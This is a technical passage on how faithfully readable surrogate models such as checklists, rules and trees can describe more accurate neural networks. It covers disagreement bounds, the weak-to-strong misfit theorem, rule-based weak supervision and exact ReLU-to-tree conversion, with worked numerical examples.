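disagreement = b + c + the part of d where the two wrong answers differ

With the cells above, disagreement would be between 11%, if the models always made the same mistake, and 17%, if they never did.

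Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). Among 71 models answering questions with four options, the average pair matched in 60% of these cases, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models answering questions with mostly ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

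At a 60% match rate, 24 of the lender's 60 shared failures would be extra disagreements, raising total disagreement from 11% to 13.4%. At a 42% match rate, total disagreement would be about 14.5%. Models answering the Colombian law questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was wrong but attractive. At that rate, total disagreement would be about 11.8%. A six-rule checklist might share fewer mistakes with its student than two language models share with each other. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different designs.

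### Letting the explanation depart from the surrogate

So far the explanation has copied the surrogate exactly. Suppose it can depart from the surrogate on a share δ (delta) of cases. In any case where the explanation agrees with both models, the models must also agree with each other. So wherever the student and the surrogate disagree, the explanation must disagree with at least one of them:

disagreement of student and surrogate ≤ δ + disagreement of explanation and student

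The left side is at least the accuracy gap, so rearranging gives:

disagreement of explanation and student ≥ accuracy gap − δ

This is a form of the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls it a well-known fact about classification errors.

If the second lender's explanation departs from the checklist for 30 applicants, it must still misdescribe the network for at least 40. That is the minimum when we know only the models' accuracies. If we also know that the models disagree on 110 applicants, the minimum is 80. The explanation reaches 80 only if all 30 departures fall among those 110 applicants. A departure where the models agree adds a misdescription, because in a yes/no task the explanation then contradicts both models.

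To describe the stronger model correctly in every case, the explanation must depart from the checklist on exactly the 110 cases where the two models disagree. Each correction makes the explanation unfaithful to the checklist in one more case, so no explanation that implies a single answer per applicant can be fully faithful to both models.

### Predictions that are numbers

When models predict prices or costs, they almost never give exactly the same number, so counting disagreements is pointless. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error across all cases. We can measure the difference between the two models in the same way, by comparing their predictions with each other instead of with the true values.

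RMSE works as a distance. If there are 1,000 houses, each model's predictions form a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and so do the true prices. The distance from the surrogate to the truth cannot exceed the distance from the surrogate to the student plus the distance from the student to the truth. Therefore:

RMS difference between the models ≥ surrogate's RMSE − student's RMSE

For example, if a network's RMSE is $40,000 and a linear formula's is $55,000, the RMS difference between their predictions must be at least $15,000 and at most $95,000, the sum of the two errors. If an explanation's predictions have an RMS difference of at most δ from the formula's, their RMS difference from the network's must be at least $15,000 − δ.

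The square root matters because the gap between two models' squared errors can be larger than the squared difference between their predictions. If, for a single house, the network is $1 too high and the formula is $2 too high, their squared errors are 1 and 4, a gap of 3, but the squared difference between their predictions is only 1. Subtracting one R² from another doesn't give a valid minimum either, because R² is based on squared errors.

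For models that predict probabilities, the squared version can give an exact answer. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Burger shows that if we take the student's probabilities as the true ones, the surrogate's expected loss exceeds the student's by exactly the squared difference between their predictions. Suppose an applicant's true chance of default is 30%, the student predicts 30% and the surrogate predicts 50%. Their expected losses are 0.21 and 0.25, which differ by 0.04, or 0.2 squared. In practice the student's probabilities are rarely exactly right, so the difference in measured losses may not match the squared difference in predictions.

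### Why 95% fidelity may not be enough

Suppose a network is 92% accurate and a simple, readable model is 87% accurate. The five-point lead is the reason for using the network. An engineer fits a readable surrogate to the network with 95% fidelity.

At 95% fidelity, the surrogate's accuracy depends on whether the network or the surrogate is right in the remaining 5% of cases. If the network is right in all of them, the surrogate is 87% accurate, no better than the simple model. If each is right in half of them, the surrogate is 92% accurate, the same as the network.

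Since the surrogate's accuracy can fall below the student's by no more than their disagreement, we can calculate how much of the lead a given fidelity guarantees:

advantage recovered ≥ 1 − disagreement / student's lead over the simple model

If a surrogate agrees with the stronger model on 95% of cases, it must recover at least half of that model's accuracy lead when the lead is ten points and at least three quarters when it is twenty, but it may recover none when the lead is five. The trees that Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN grew by querying neural networks were faithful enough for a guarantee on only one of four tasks. On that task, heart disease, the TREPAN tree disagreed with the network on 5.9% of cases and the network led an ordinary decision tree by 13.5 points, so the TREPAN tree was guaranteed to recover 0.56 of the lead and recovered 0.80. On the other three tasks, disagreement was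 larger than the network's lead, so fidelity guaranteed nothing, although the trees recovered between 0.29 and 0.53 of the lead. On congressional votes, for example, 95.9% fidelity was too low because the network led by only three points.

Rudin objects that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, which is too often to trust either. The objection is stronger when the black box is at most ten percentage points more accurate than the surrogate, because the 10% the explanation gets wrong may include every case that made the black box worth using.

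### Eshbaugh's experiments

Eshbaugh tested how much of a network's advantage survives in a linear surrogate. The measure of fidelity, called the *linearity score*, is the R² between the network's outputs and those of the surrogate. If f is the network and g the linear formula fitted to it, then:

linearity score = 1 − (mean squared difference between f and g) / (variance of f)

A score of 0 means that the formula does no better than predicting the network's average output every time.

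*Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025), an earlier version of *Faithful to What?*, compared three models on each of four data sets. The models were a linear regression trained on the true values, a small neural network, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs. One data set was artificial, with y equal to x·sin(x) plus noise. The others covered medical insurance costs, concrete strength, and house prices in California districts from the 1990 census. The first three columns of figures show R² against the true values, and the last is calculated from them.

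| Data set | Plain linear | Network | Surrogate | Linearity score | Advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Concrete | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| California housing | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

The surrogate recovered none of the network's lead on any data set. On the artificial curve, the low linearity score makes the poor fit clear, since a straight line cannot follow a curve that rises on both sides of zero before turning down again. The insurance result is more troubling, because a surrogate with a score of 0.92 looks like a good account of the network but captures nothing that made the network better than a plain regression.

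Eshbaugh's discussion of the insurance result gives the surrogate's R² against the real costs as 0.6659, which is probably a copying error. That number is identical to the linearity score for concrete, while the results table has 0.7835 and five repeated runs averaged 0.7832. If the lower figure were correct, the advantage recovered would be about minus 1.4 (minus 1.2 from figures rounded to two decimals). With 0.78 it is zero, meaning the surrogate was no worse than the regression but kept none of the network's advantage over it.

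The insurance figures also show why we need to convert R² to RMSE before applying the bound. The network's R² was 0.084 higher than the surrogate's, but the linearity score was only 0.081 short of perfect, so comparing these two numbers directly would wrongly suggest that the bound was violated. In standard deviations of the real costs, the network's RMSE was 0.36 and the surrogate's was 0.47, so their predictions had to differ by at least 0.10. The actual difference was two to three times that minimum, assuming the network's predictions varied about as much as the costs.

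A recovery of about zero was almost inevitable with this design. Linear regression finds the linear formula with the smallest squared error on its training data. The surrogate is also a linear formula, so its squared error on that data can't be lower, however good the network is. The experiments show that high fidelity and zero recovery can occur together, but not how often a richer surrogate would lose the network's advantage. Craven and Shavlik's trees recovered part of the advantage on all four of their tasks.

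The study is also small. It has one author and uses three real data sets, networks with two or three hidden layers of at most 128 units, and only linear surrogates. It covers numerical prediction but not classification.

In Eshbaugh's California test, which does not depend on a comparison with linear regression, the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in middle-income districts but better in the richest tenth. By the triangle inequality, the two models' predictions had to differ by at least the gap between their RMSEs, whichever model was more accurate. That gap was 0.199 in the middle-income districts and 0.086 in the richest. In the richest districts, an explanation based on the surrogate would misdescribe the network even though the surrogate predicted prices better.

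### Equal accuracy, other data and reasons

If the two models are equally accurate, the gap is zero and so is the minimum disagreement. Two models that are each 90% accurate can agree on every case or disagree on as many as 20%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* gives the simplest example of complete agreement, which is running the same deterministic training program twice. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) write that many prediction tasks allow a large set of almost equally accurate models that conflict on a significant fraction of cases. A borrower's approval can therefore depend on which of these models the lender chose.

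Rudin's example compares COMPAS, an American tool for predicting rearrest, with a three-rule list that predicts rearrest equally well. Their equal accuracy is a good reason to use the list instead of COMPAS, but it is no evidence that the list explains COMPAS's predictions, because the two could still disagree about many prisoners.

Two models with the same overall accuracy can also differ widely in accuracy within groups. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are employees and half are self-employed. The network is ten percentage points more accurate than the checklist on employees and ten points less accurate on the self-employed. Overall accuracy is the same, but the models must disagree on at least 10% of each group, and therefore on at least 10% of all applicants. The overall disagreement rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by group size, so a lender that knows the accuracy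 gap in each group can calculate a higher minimum than the overall gap gives.

The minimum also applies only to the cases on which someone measured the gap. In *NeuroRule* (2026), rule sets evolved to imitate neural networks on three clinical data sets were mostly slightly less accurate than the networks on familiar kinds of data but more accurate on unfamiliar kinds. The California house prices showed a similar reversal. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* includes a limit on how much disagreement can change between two populations, but that limit depends on the largest change that any pair of models under consideration could show, which a bank with data from only one population cannot calculate.

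The four cells show only the models' answers, not their reasons. Two models could agree on all 1,000 applicants, and so have no accuracy gap, yet reach every decision for different reasons.

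## Students trained on the surrogate's own answers

The limits on disagreement hold for any two models, however they were trained. We can work out more when the surrogate was also the teacher, for example when the bank runs its checklist over old applications and trains a network on the results, without data on who repaid. Students trained this way often become more accurate than their teachers, even though their training labels include the teachers' mistakes.

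### Small models teaching large ones

The current research on this effect began at OpenAI with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used small models to stand in for the people. They fine-tuned a small language model (trained it a little further on one task) using true labels. The small model then labelled fresh examples, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels. They repeated this with models of many sizes on 22 language tasks with yes/no answers, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

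Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, an effect now called weak-to-strong generalization. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level teacher typically closed about half the gap between that teacher and GPT-4 trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues call this share the performance gap recovered. On chatbot preferences, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap, and on chess the smallest teachers produced almost no gain.

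The researchers also counted how often students and teachers gave the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. So the teacher's answers described a small student better than a large one, and the difference was greatest where the teacher was wrong.

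Burns and colleagues widened this difference by rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted its labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the true answers more often than the teacher's, so the true answers would predict its behavior better than the answers it was trained on.

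Longer training can make a student copy its teacher's errors. On chatbot preferences, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data because they had started to fit those errors. Stopping earlier may therefore make the student more accurate but the teacher a worse description of it.

The teachers in these experiments were small language models rather than readable rules, so they could not have served as explanations. Their mistakes may also differ from a checklist's. Early experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that students improve more when the teacher's errors are hard to imitate, and a six-rule checklist's errors may be easy to imitate because they follow from a few simple conditions.

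### The misfit theorem

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that a student's improvement is related to its misfit, which is its average error when scored against the teacher's answers. The theorem applies to models that predict numbers, with error measured as the average squared difference.

Suppose a lender wants to predict the loss on each loan. Two loans are alike in every way that matters, and each has an expected loss of €1,000. The teacher is a formula that wrongly gives weight to the applicant's postcode, so it predicts €3,000 for one loan and €1,000 for the other. The student has no information that separates the two loans, so it must give both the same prediction. The prediction closest to the teacher's two answers is their average, €2,000.

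If we measure in thousands of euros, the teacher's average squared error is 2, the student's is 1, and the misfit is also 1. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the misfit. The student did better than the teacher because it could not copy the teacher's false distinction.

In general, a student can produce only certain prediction functions, and training picks the one closest to the teacher's. The theorem requires the set of available functions to be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The closest function is called the teacher's *projection* onto the set.

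We can picture the set as a floor and the teacher as a lamp hanging above it. The student is the point on the floor directly below the lamp, and the truth is another point on the floor. The lines from the student to the lamp and to the truth meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the lamp to the truth equals the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. If the floor has an edge and the lamp hangs beyond it, the student is at the edge and the angle can be wider than a right angle. When it is wider, the squared distance from the lamp to the truth is larger than the sum.

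For the proof, let w be the teacher's predictions, s the student's and f the true values, and let d(a, b) be the average of (a − b)² over all cases. The theorem is:

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w)

In words, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. The proof has five steps:

1. Write w − f as (w − s) + (s − f) and square it. This gives d(w, f) = d(w, s) + d(s, f) + 2K, where K is the average of (w − s)(s − f). The theorem follows if K is not negative.
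2. Move a small fraction t of the way from the student to the truth, to p = s + t(f − s). The set is convex and contains both s and f, so it also contains p.
3. Expand the distance from the teacher to p in the same way: d(w, p) = d(w, s) + 2tK + t²d(s, f).
4. No function in the set is closer to the teacher than s, so d(w, p) is at least d(w, s). Therefore 2tK + t²d(s, f) ≥ 0, and dividing by t gives 2K + t·d(s, f) ≥ 0. This holds however small t is, so K cannot be negative.
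5. It follows that d(w, f) ≥ d(w, s) + d(s, f), which rearranges to the theorem.

The proof assumes that the student's set is convex and contains the truth, and that training finds the best fit to the teacher over the whole population of cases. Convexity is realistic when engineers freeze most of a network and train only its final linear layer. The proof makes no assumption about the teacher, which could be a network, a formula or a checklist that outputs numbers. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and trains on a limited sample. This version adds error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the sample grows.

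The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. If the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, the closest function is the teacher's own, so both the misfit and the gain are zero. With unlimited cases and complete training, a network large enough to represent the bank's checklist would copy it. The network can improve on the checklist only if something stops it from copying, such as limited data, early stopping or features that make the checklist's mistakes hard to express.

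### When misfit is not improvement

If the student cannot represent the truth, a large misfit may mean that it has become worse than the teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show this with two imaginary worlds that have the same inputs, teacher and student but different true values. The misfit is 1 in both. In one world, the student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's (4.25 against 3.25), and in the other it is 3 lower (8.25 against 11.25). Telling the worlds apart requires some true labels, because the two models' predictions are the same in both, however many cases are compared.

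Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal in experiments on artificial data. When a two-layer network taught an eight-layer one on 100 tasks, the student's gain in accuracy was almost equal to the misfit. When they swapped the networks, the misfit was about equal to the student's loss in accuracy. The deeper network also performed like the weaker model when its earlier training included too little data for it to learn useful features. Size alone therefore doesn't show which of two models should count as stronger.

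Charikar and colleagues then tested the theorem on three sets of molecules, with a large pretrained network as the student and eight much smaller networks as teachers. Their plots show the gain rising with the misfit, but their tables show that the student's average error was above the theorem's limit for every teacher on all three sets, so the student improved on its teacher by less than the misfit. For predictions of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the error exceeded the limit by only 0.04 to 0.17, on errors of 1.07 to 1.24. For predictions of solubility in water, it exceeded the limit by 1.1 to 3.4, and for four of the eight teachers the limit was below zero, which is impossible for a squared error. The researchers take the negative limits as a sign that the extra error terms were not negligible.

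### Probabilities instead of amounts

Most classifiers output probabilities, and engineers usually train them with *cross-entropy*, which penalises a model more when it gives the correct answer a lower probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to a large family of losses called Bregman divergences. Squared error belongs to this family, and cross-entropy differs from one of its members only by an amount that the student cannot change. For cross-entropy, the misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

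The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which model comes first, and this extension requires training with the opposite order from the standard one. The usual set of student classifiers also isn't convex, because averaging the probabilities of two logistic models doesn't generally produce another logistic model. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted mix of k logistic models, which leaves an error term proportional to 1/√k.

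The researchers tested mixes of 100 models on four text data sets and two image data sets. Students with a larger misfit generally had a lower loss, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. One significant reason was that the students could not represent the truth, since they still made errors when they trained on true labels. Misfit and gain matched more closely when the researchers measured both models against the best student trained on true labels, rather than against the labels themselves. The theorem also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, although a lower cross-entropy usually comes with more correct answers.

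The misfit between student and teacher also limits how much the student can gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a classifier's improvement over its teacher cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the divergence between them. Training on the teacher's labels reduces this divergence, so the training objective limits how far the student can improve.

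### Misfit as a measure of misdescription

The misfit is the average squared error from using the teacher's answers to predict the student's, so it also measures how inaccurately the teacher's answers describe the student's. Like disagreement, it requires no true labels to measure.

A lender that knows both models' errors can bound the misfit without comparing their predictions. Suppose the teacher's average squared error is 0.30 and the student's is 0.20. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square difference between the models is at least √0.30 − √0.20, or about 0.10, and at most √0.30 + √0.20, or about 0.995. Squaring these gives a misfit between about 0.01 and 0.99. If its assumptions hold, the theorem lowers the upper limit to 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

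The misfit ranges from 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the angle in the proof. If the student can produce every linear combination of its features, the set has no edges, so the angle is 90 degrees and the misfit is 0.10. The misfit is 0.01 if the student lies on a straight line between the teacher and the truth. This could happen if a cap on the student's predictions stopped it from following the teacher's exaggerated ones.

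Counting disagreements seems to give the opposite result. If a yes/no teacher is wrong on 30% of cases and its student on 20%, they must disagree on at least 10% of cases, so the accuracy gap is the minimum disagreement, not the maximum. Changing one answer can correct at most one mistake, but a small change to a number can reduce the squared error by more than the square of the change. For the house that one model priced $1 too high and the other $2 too high, the squared errors differ by 3, while the square of the difference between the prices is only 1.

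The upper limit doesn't apply to counts because it depends on convexity. A yes/no classifier can't answer with a weighted average of "yes" and "no", so the set of such classifiers is not convex. Some of the student's changes can therefore turn right answers into wrong ones, and disagreement can be much larger than the accuracy gap. Charikar and colleagues point out that under their assumptions all the misfit is in the right direction, whereas in classification the kind of disagreement may matter.

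### What makes a student depart from its teacher

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed three ways in which a student can come to beat its teacher.

- **Removing noise.** The teacher and the student are both linear formulas, and each is trained with a penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting. If the teacher's penalty was too small, its weights contain noise from its training data, and the student's own penalty can shrink that noise. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above the best value, the student never wins in this way.
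- **A better-suited penalty.** Earlier training may have shown the student which combinations of inputs tend to matter, so that it penalises weights on those combinations less. Such a student can beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty.
- **Combining knowledge.** Some tasks have an easy part and a hard part. Moniri and Hassani's example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary as well as reasoning. The teacher learns only the easy part. The student already has the hard part from earlier training and learns the easy part from the teacher's labels, although too much training on those labels could make it forget the hard part.

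A student can remove noise even when it is the more limited of the two models. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that a student that stops training early can have lower error than its teacher because it never learns the teacher's noise.

These mechanisms have different consequences for using the teacher as an explanation. If the student has only removed noise, the teacher's formula still has the right inputs but somewhat wrong weights, and adjusting the weights could fix it. If the student has added knowledge of its own, the formula has no term for that knowledge, so adjusting the weights would not capture it.

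### Hand-written rules as teachers

Readable teachers are common in programmatic weak supervision, a branch of machine learning in which people write rules to label training data because labelling by hand is too expensive. Ratner, Bach and colleagues introduced *Snorkel*, a widely used system for this, in 2017. Its users write short programs called *labelling functions*, each of which labels the cases it covers and leaves the rest unlabelled. For instance, one might mark a sentence as linking a drug to an illness if "causes" appears between their names. Snorkel estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without any true labels. It then combines their labels into probabilities and uses these to train a model such as a neural network.

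A network trained on labels from the labelling functions can go beyond them in two ways, which Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) describe in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It can give the right answer where a function gives the wrong one (*pseudolabel correction*), or answer well where no function applies (*coverage expansion*). The labelling functions therefore may not fully explain the finished network, even though they are readable and supplied all its labels.

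They tested both with a very simple teacher for film reviews. The teacher marks a review as positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and abstains if the counts are equal. The student was a linear classifier trained on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns text into numbers. The student figures below are the worst from five training runs.

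| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule wrong, where it applies | 11% | 33% |
| Student disagrees with the rule | 12% | 29% |
| Student wrong, where the rule applies | 4% | 35% |
| Student wrong, where the rule abstains | 16% | 29% |

On negative reviews, the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes. Per 100 negative reviews that the rule covers, the student disagreed with the rule on 12 and made 7 fewer mistakes than the rule. There are only two possible answers, so each disagreement either corrects a mistake or introduces one. Assuming that the worst figures came from the same run, we estimate that the student corrected about 9.5 mistakes and introduced about 2.5.

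On positive reviews, the student disagreed with the rule much more often than on negative reviews, so the rule described it less well. The student was also no more accurate than the rule. In 100 positive reviews, it corrected about 13.5 of the rule's mistakes and introduced about 15.5 new ones.

### Why a student fails to copy a rule's mistakes

A rule makes the same mistake whenever the same words appear, so a student could learn the mistakes as easily as the correct labels. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the rule exactly, and be useless on reviews that contain neither word. The rule would describe this student perfectly on every review it covered.

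The SentenceBERT student, by contrast, tends to treat reviews with similar meanings alike. Suppose a negative review uses "incredible" sarcastically, so the rule labels it positive. Many paraphrases of that review use "horrible" instead, and the rule labels those correctly. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer cannot copy the mistake without also mislabeling the paraphrases, so fitting the labels as a whole pushes it towards the correct answer.

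Lang and colleagues measure how well the mislabelled reviews connect to correctly labelled ones with a number c, which they call *expansion*. Let α be the rule's error rate on the reviews it covers. For a student whose answers never change under paraphrase, and under some further conditions, they prove that:

student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the rule + α × (1 − 1.5c)

If c is 0, this is the triangle inequality. If c is above two thirds, the last term is negative, so the student must be wrong less often than it disagrees with the rule. For negative reviews, the estimated c was 0.85, and the student's error (4%) was lower than its disagreement with the rule (12%), as expected. For positive reviews, the estimated c was 0.50, and the student's error (35%) was higher than its disagreement (29%). A tighter version of the formula, which also allows for answers that do change, gave limits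 of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. These limits correctly indicated that the student would improve on the rule for negative reviews and might not for positive ones. The results cover only one data set and one pair of words, and Lang and colleagues could estimate c only roughly.

Disagreement with the teacher raises the limit on the student's error in Lang and colleagues' formula but lowers it in the misfit theorem. The misfit theorem assumes that the truth is among the functions available to the student and that the student is the available function closest to the teacher, so the student's departures from the teacher must reduce the error. Lang and colleagues' formula covers any sufficiently stable classifier, including one that departs from the teacher where the teacher was right.

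Students inherit some of their teachers' mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students still perform worse than models trained on true labels, and cites recent theory that attributes this partly to systematic mistakes inherited from the teacher. When someone uses the rules to explain the student, the rules correctly describe each inherited mistake but lose fidelity when the student corrects one.

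### Cases that no rule covers

The bank's checklist has a default rule, so it always gives an answer, but labelling functions often give none. Where they abstain, they offer no description of the student's answer, right or wrong. A fidelity score that covers only the labelled cases doesn't show this gap.

Suppose a two-word rule applies to 200 of 1,000 reviews and matches the student on 160 of them. Its fidelity is 80% where it applies, but it gives the student's answer for only 16% of all reviews. The misfit has the same limitation because it compares the student's answers with the teacher's, and there are none to compare on the other 800 reviews.

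Someone might complete the explanation with a default such as "all other reviews are negative". If the student rates 400 of the 800 uncovered reviews as positive, the default raises the number of misdescribed reviews from 40 to 440. It also wrongly implies that the student treats the absence of both words as a sign of a bad film.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) proposes that students learn to answer these cases from training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher recognises, and a harder one that only the student can use. For example, a review might say "incredible" and also praise the film's pacing. The student learns from the label that praise for pacing goes with positive reviews, and can then judge a review that mentions pacing but contains neither of the teacher's words. In tests that included nine data sets labelled by rules,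 students did better as the share of these overlapping examples rose. In a controlled experiment, the gains came mainly on cases with only the harder pattern. Explaining the student's answers on such reviews would require new rules about pacing, because the original rules mention only two words.

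## What keeping the explanation small costs

Without a limit on size, a surrogate can always match the model it imitates exactly. If a loan application consisted of 33 yes/no facts, the bank could run its network on every possible application and list the answers in a table. The table would have 100% fidelity, but it would also have about 8.6 billion rows. When the bank is free to change the rules, they differ from the network only because they have to be short enough for a person to read.

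### Copying a network exactly

An exact copy of a common kind of network, one built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), can be much smaller than a full table. A ReLU outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so once we know which units have positive input, the network computes a single linear formula. A tree can therefore test the hidden units one at a time and put the matching formula at the end of each path. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one whose signals travel only from input to output) has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind.

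These trees are harder to read than the bank's checklist. Whether a unit is on depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, so a single condition can involve every fact about the applicant. The number of possible paths also doubles with each hidden unit, so ten units allow 1,024 paths and thirty allow more than a billion. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the same relation in reverse to represent a tree with 2^M leaves using only M neurons.

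In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) converted small networks with two hidden layers of five units into decision trees for 20 tasks. Their program deletes paths whose conditions contradict one another. The pruned trees had 100% fidelity and averaged 10 to 282 rules, depending on the task, with 9 to 11 conditions per rule. For comparison, they also fitted trees to the networks' answers using C5, a standard program whose trees test one input at a time.

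| Task | Exact tree: rules | Exact tree: conditions per rule | C5 tree: fidelity | C5 tree: rules | C5 tree: conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a room occupied? | 13.5 | 11 | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Is a pixel human skin? | 28.9 | 11 | 91.9% | 48.3 | 2.6 |
| Which way does a scale tip? | 20.4 | 10 | 84.6% | 19.0 | 2.9 |
| Which way should a sheepdog drive the flock? | 282 | 9 | 92.7% | 1,098 | 5.3 |

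For room occupancy, two or three short rules match the network almost everywhere, so an exact copy adds little. For the sheepdog, the C5 tree has nearly four times as many rules as the exact tree and still differs from the network on 7% of cases. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, and a closer fit takes more steps.

In the skin task, one C5 rule labels a pixel as skin if its blue value is above 92, its green value is at most 157 and its red value is above 231. The exact rule that Nguyen and colleagues print for comparison has eleven conditions, one of which is 0.28 × blue + 0.35 × green − 0.47 × red > −4.00.

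Exact conversion also becomes slow as networks grow. On a large physics data set, Nguyen and colleagues needed about two seconds to convert a network with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 units and 24 days for 30. Extracting only the rule for a single case took a few thousandths of a second and was still exact. A bank could therefore give each rejected applicant a faithful rule, but it would consist of about ten weighted sums.

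In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed for conversion by building only the paths that training cases follow, and adding others if new cases need them. They estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert and use 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. But they acknowledge that the trees are about as complex as the network, so the trees' interpretability "remains theoretical in nature" unless someone simplifies them further.

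### The same behaviour in one rule or 126

The size of an explanation also depends on the kinds of rules it may contain. Suppose a network accepts an applicant whenever at least five of nine conditions hold. This takes one line as an M-of-N rule, the kind Towell and Shavlik extracted from their DNA networks. It takes 126 lines if each rule can only list conditions that must all hold, because every way of choosing five conditions from nine needs its own rule.

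No shorter list of plain rules can match the network's decisions, because each set of five conditions needs its own rule. A rule that covered two different sets could require only the conditions they share, which number at most four. It would then accept an applicant who met only those conditions, but the network would reject that applicant.

Suppose the bank has room for only six rules and all 512 combinations of the nine conditions are equally common. The network accepts 256 of them. Each of the 126 rules covers 16 combinations, so six rules cover at most 96, and the list agrees with the network on at most 69% of cases. A cruder list that accepts anyone who meets at least two of the first three conditions needs only three rules and agrees with the network 71% of the time, although it accepts some people the network rejects. When space is short, rules that are sometimes false can describe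 the network better overall than rules that are each true of it.

### A tree that learns nothing until it is complete

Some behaviour is even harder to fit into a small tree. Suppose a network takes n yes/no inputs and answers "yes" when an odd number of them are "yes", a function called parity. A decision tree that tests one input at a time, and is less than n levels deep, agrees with this network on exactly half of all possible inputs. The proof is short:

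Each path to a leaf in such a tree leaves at least one input untested. Changing that input reverses the network's answer, but the case still reaches the same leaf. The cases at each leaf therefore form pairs, and the tree matches the network on exactly one case in each pair, so it matches on half of all cases.

With ten inputs, a tree nine levels deep can have 512 leaves and do no better than a coin toss. A tenth level brings it to 1,024 leaves and 100% fidelity. An engineer who added one full level at a time would see no improvement until the tenth.

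Parity is an extreme case, and real data rarely contain every combination of inputs equally often. The difficulty again depends on the kind of rule. If the tree can use M-of-N tests, four of them can determine how many of the ten inputs are "yes", and the tree needs only 11 leaves. In English, the rule takes one short sentence. A large tree may therefore mean that the network is doing something complicated, or only that trees are a poor way to describe what it does.

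### The cost on 90 data sets

A 2022 benchmark measured what is lost by keeping models readable, using 90 tabular data sets (rows and columns), each with two possible answers. The readable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Each was limited to seven leaves, rules or coefficients. The black boxes were neural networks, random forests (large collections of trees), nonlinear support vector machines, and trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements.

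For each data set, the researchers also trained readable surrogates on the answers of the best black box. They then compared the best model of each type in three ways:

- **Cost of comprehensibility:** the black box's score minus that of the readable model trained on the true answers.
- **Cost of explainability:** the black box's score minus the surrogate's.
- **Benefit of explaining:** the surrogate's score minus that of the readable model trained on the true answers.

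When the black box is ahead, dividing the benefit of explaining by the cost of comprehensibility gives the advantage recovered.

The main score was F1, which is high when a model finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms. The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 data sets, or 69%. The difference was usually small, but the black box was far ahead on a few data sets, and the readable model was far ahead on a few others. The black box's lead tended to be larger when a straight line separated the two classes poorly, and smaller when more of the data was noise or irrelevant.

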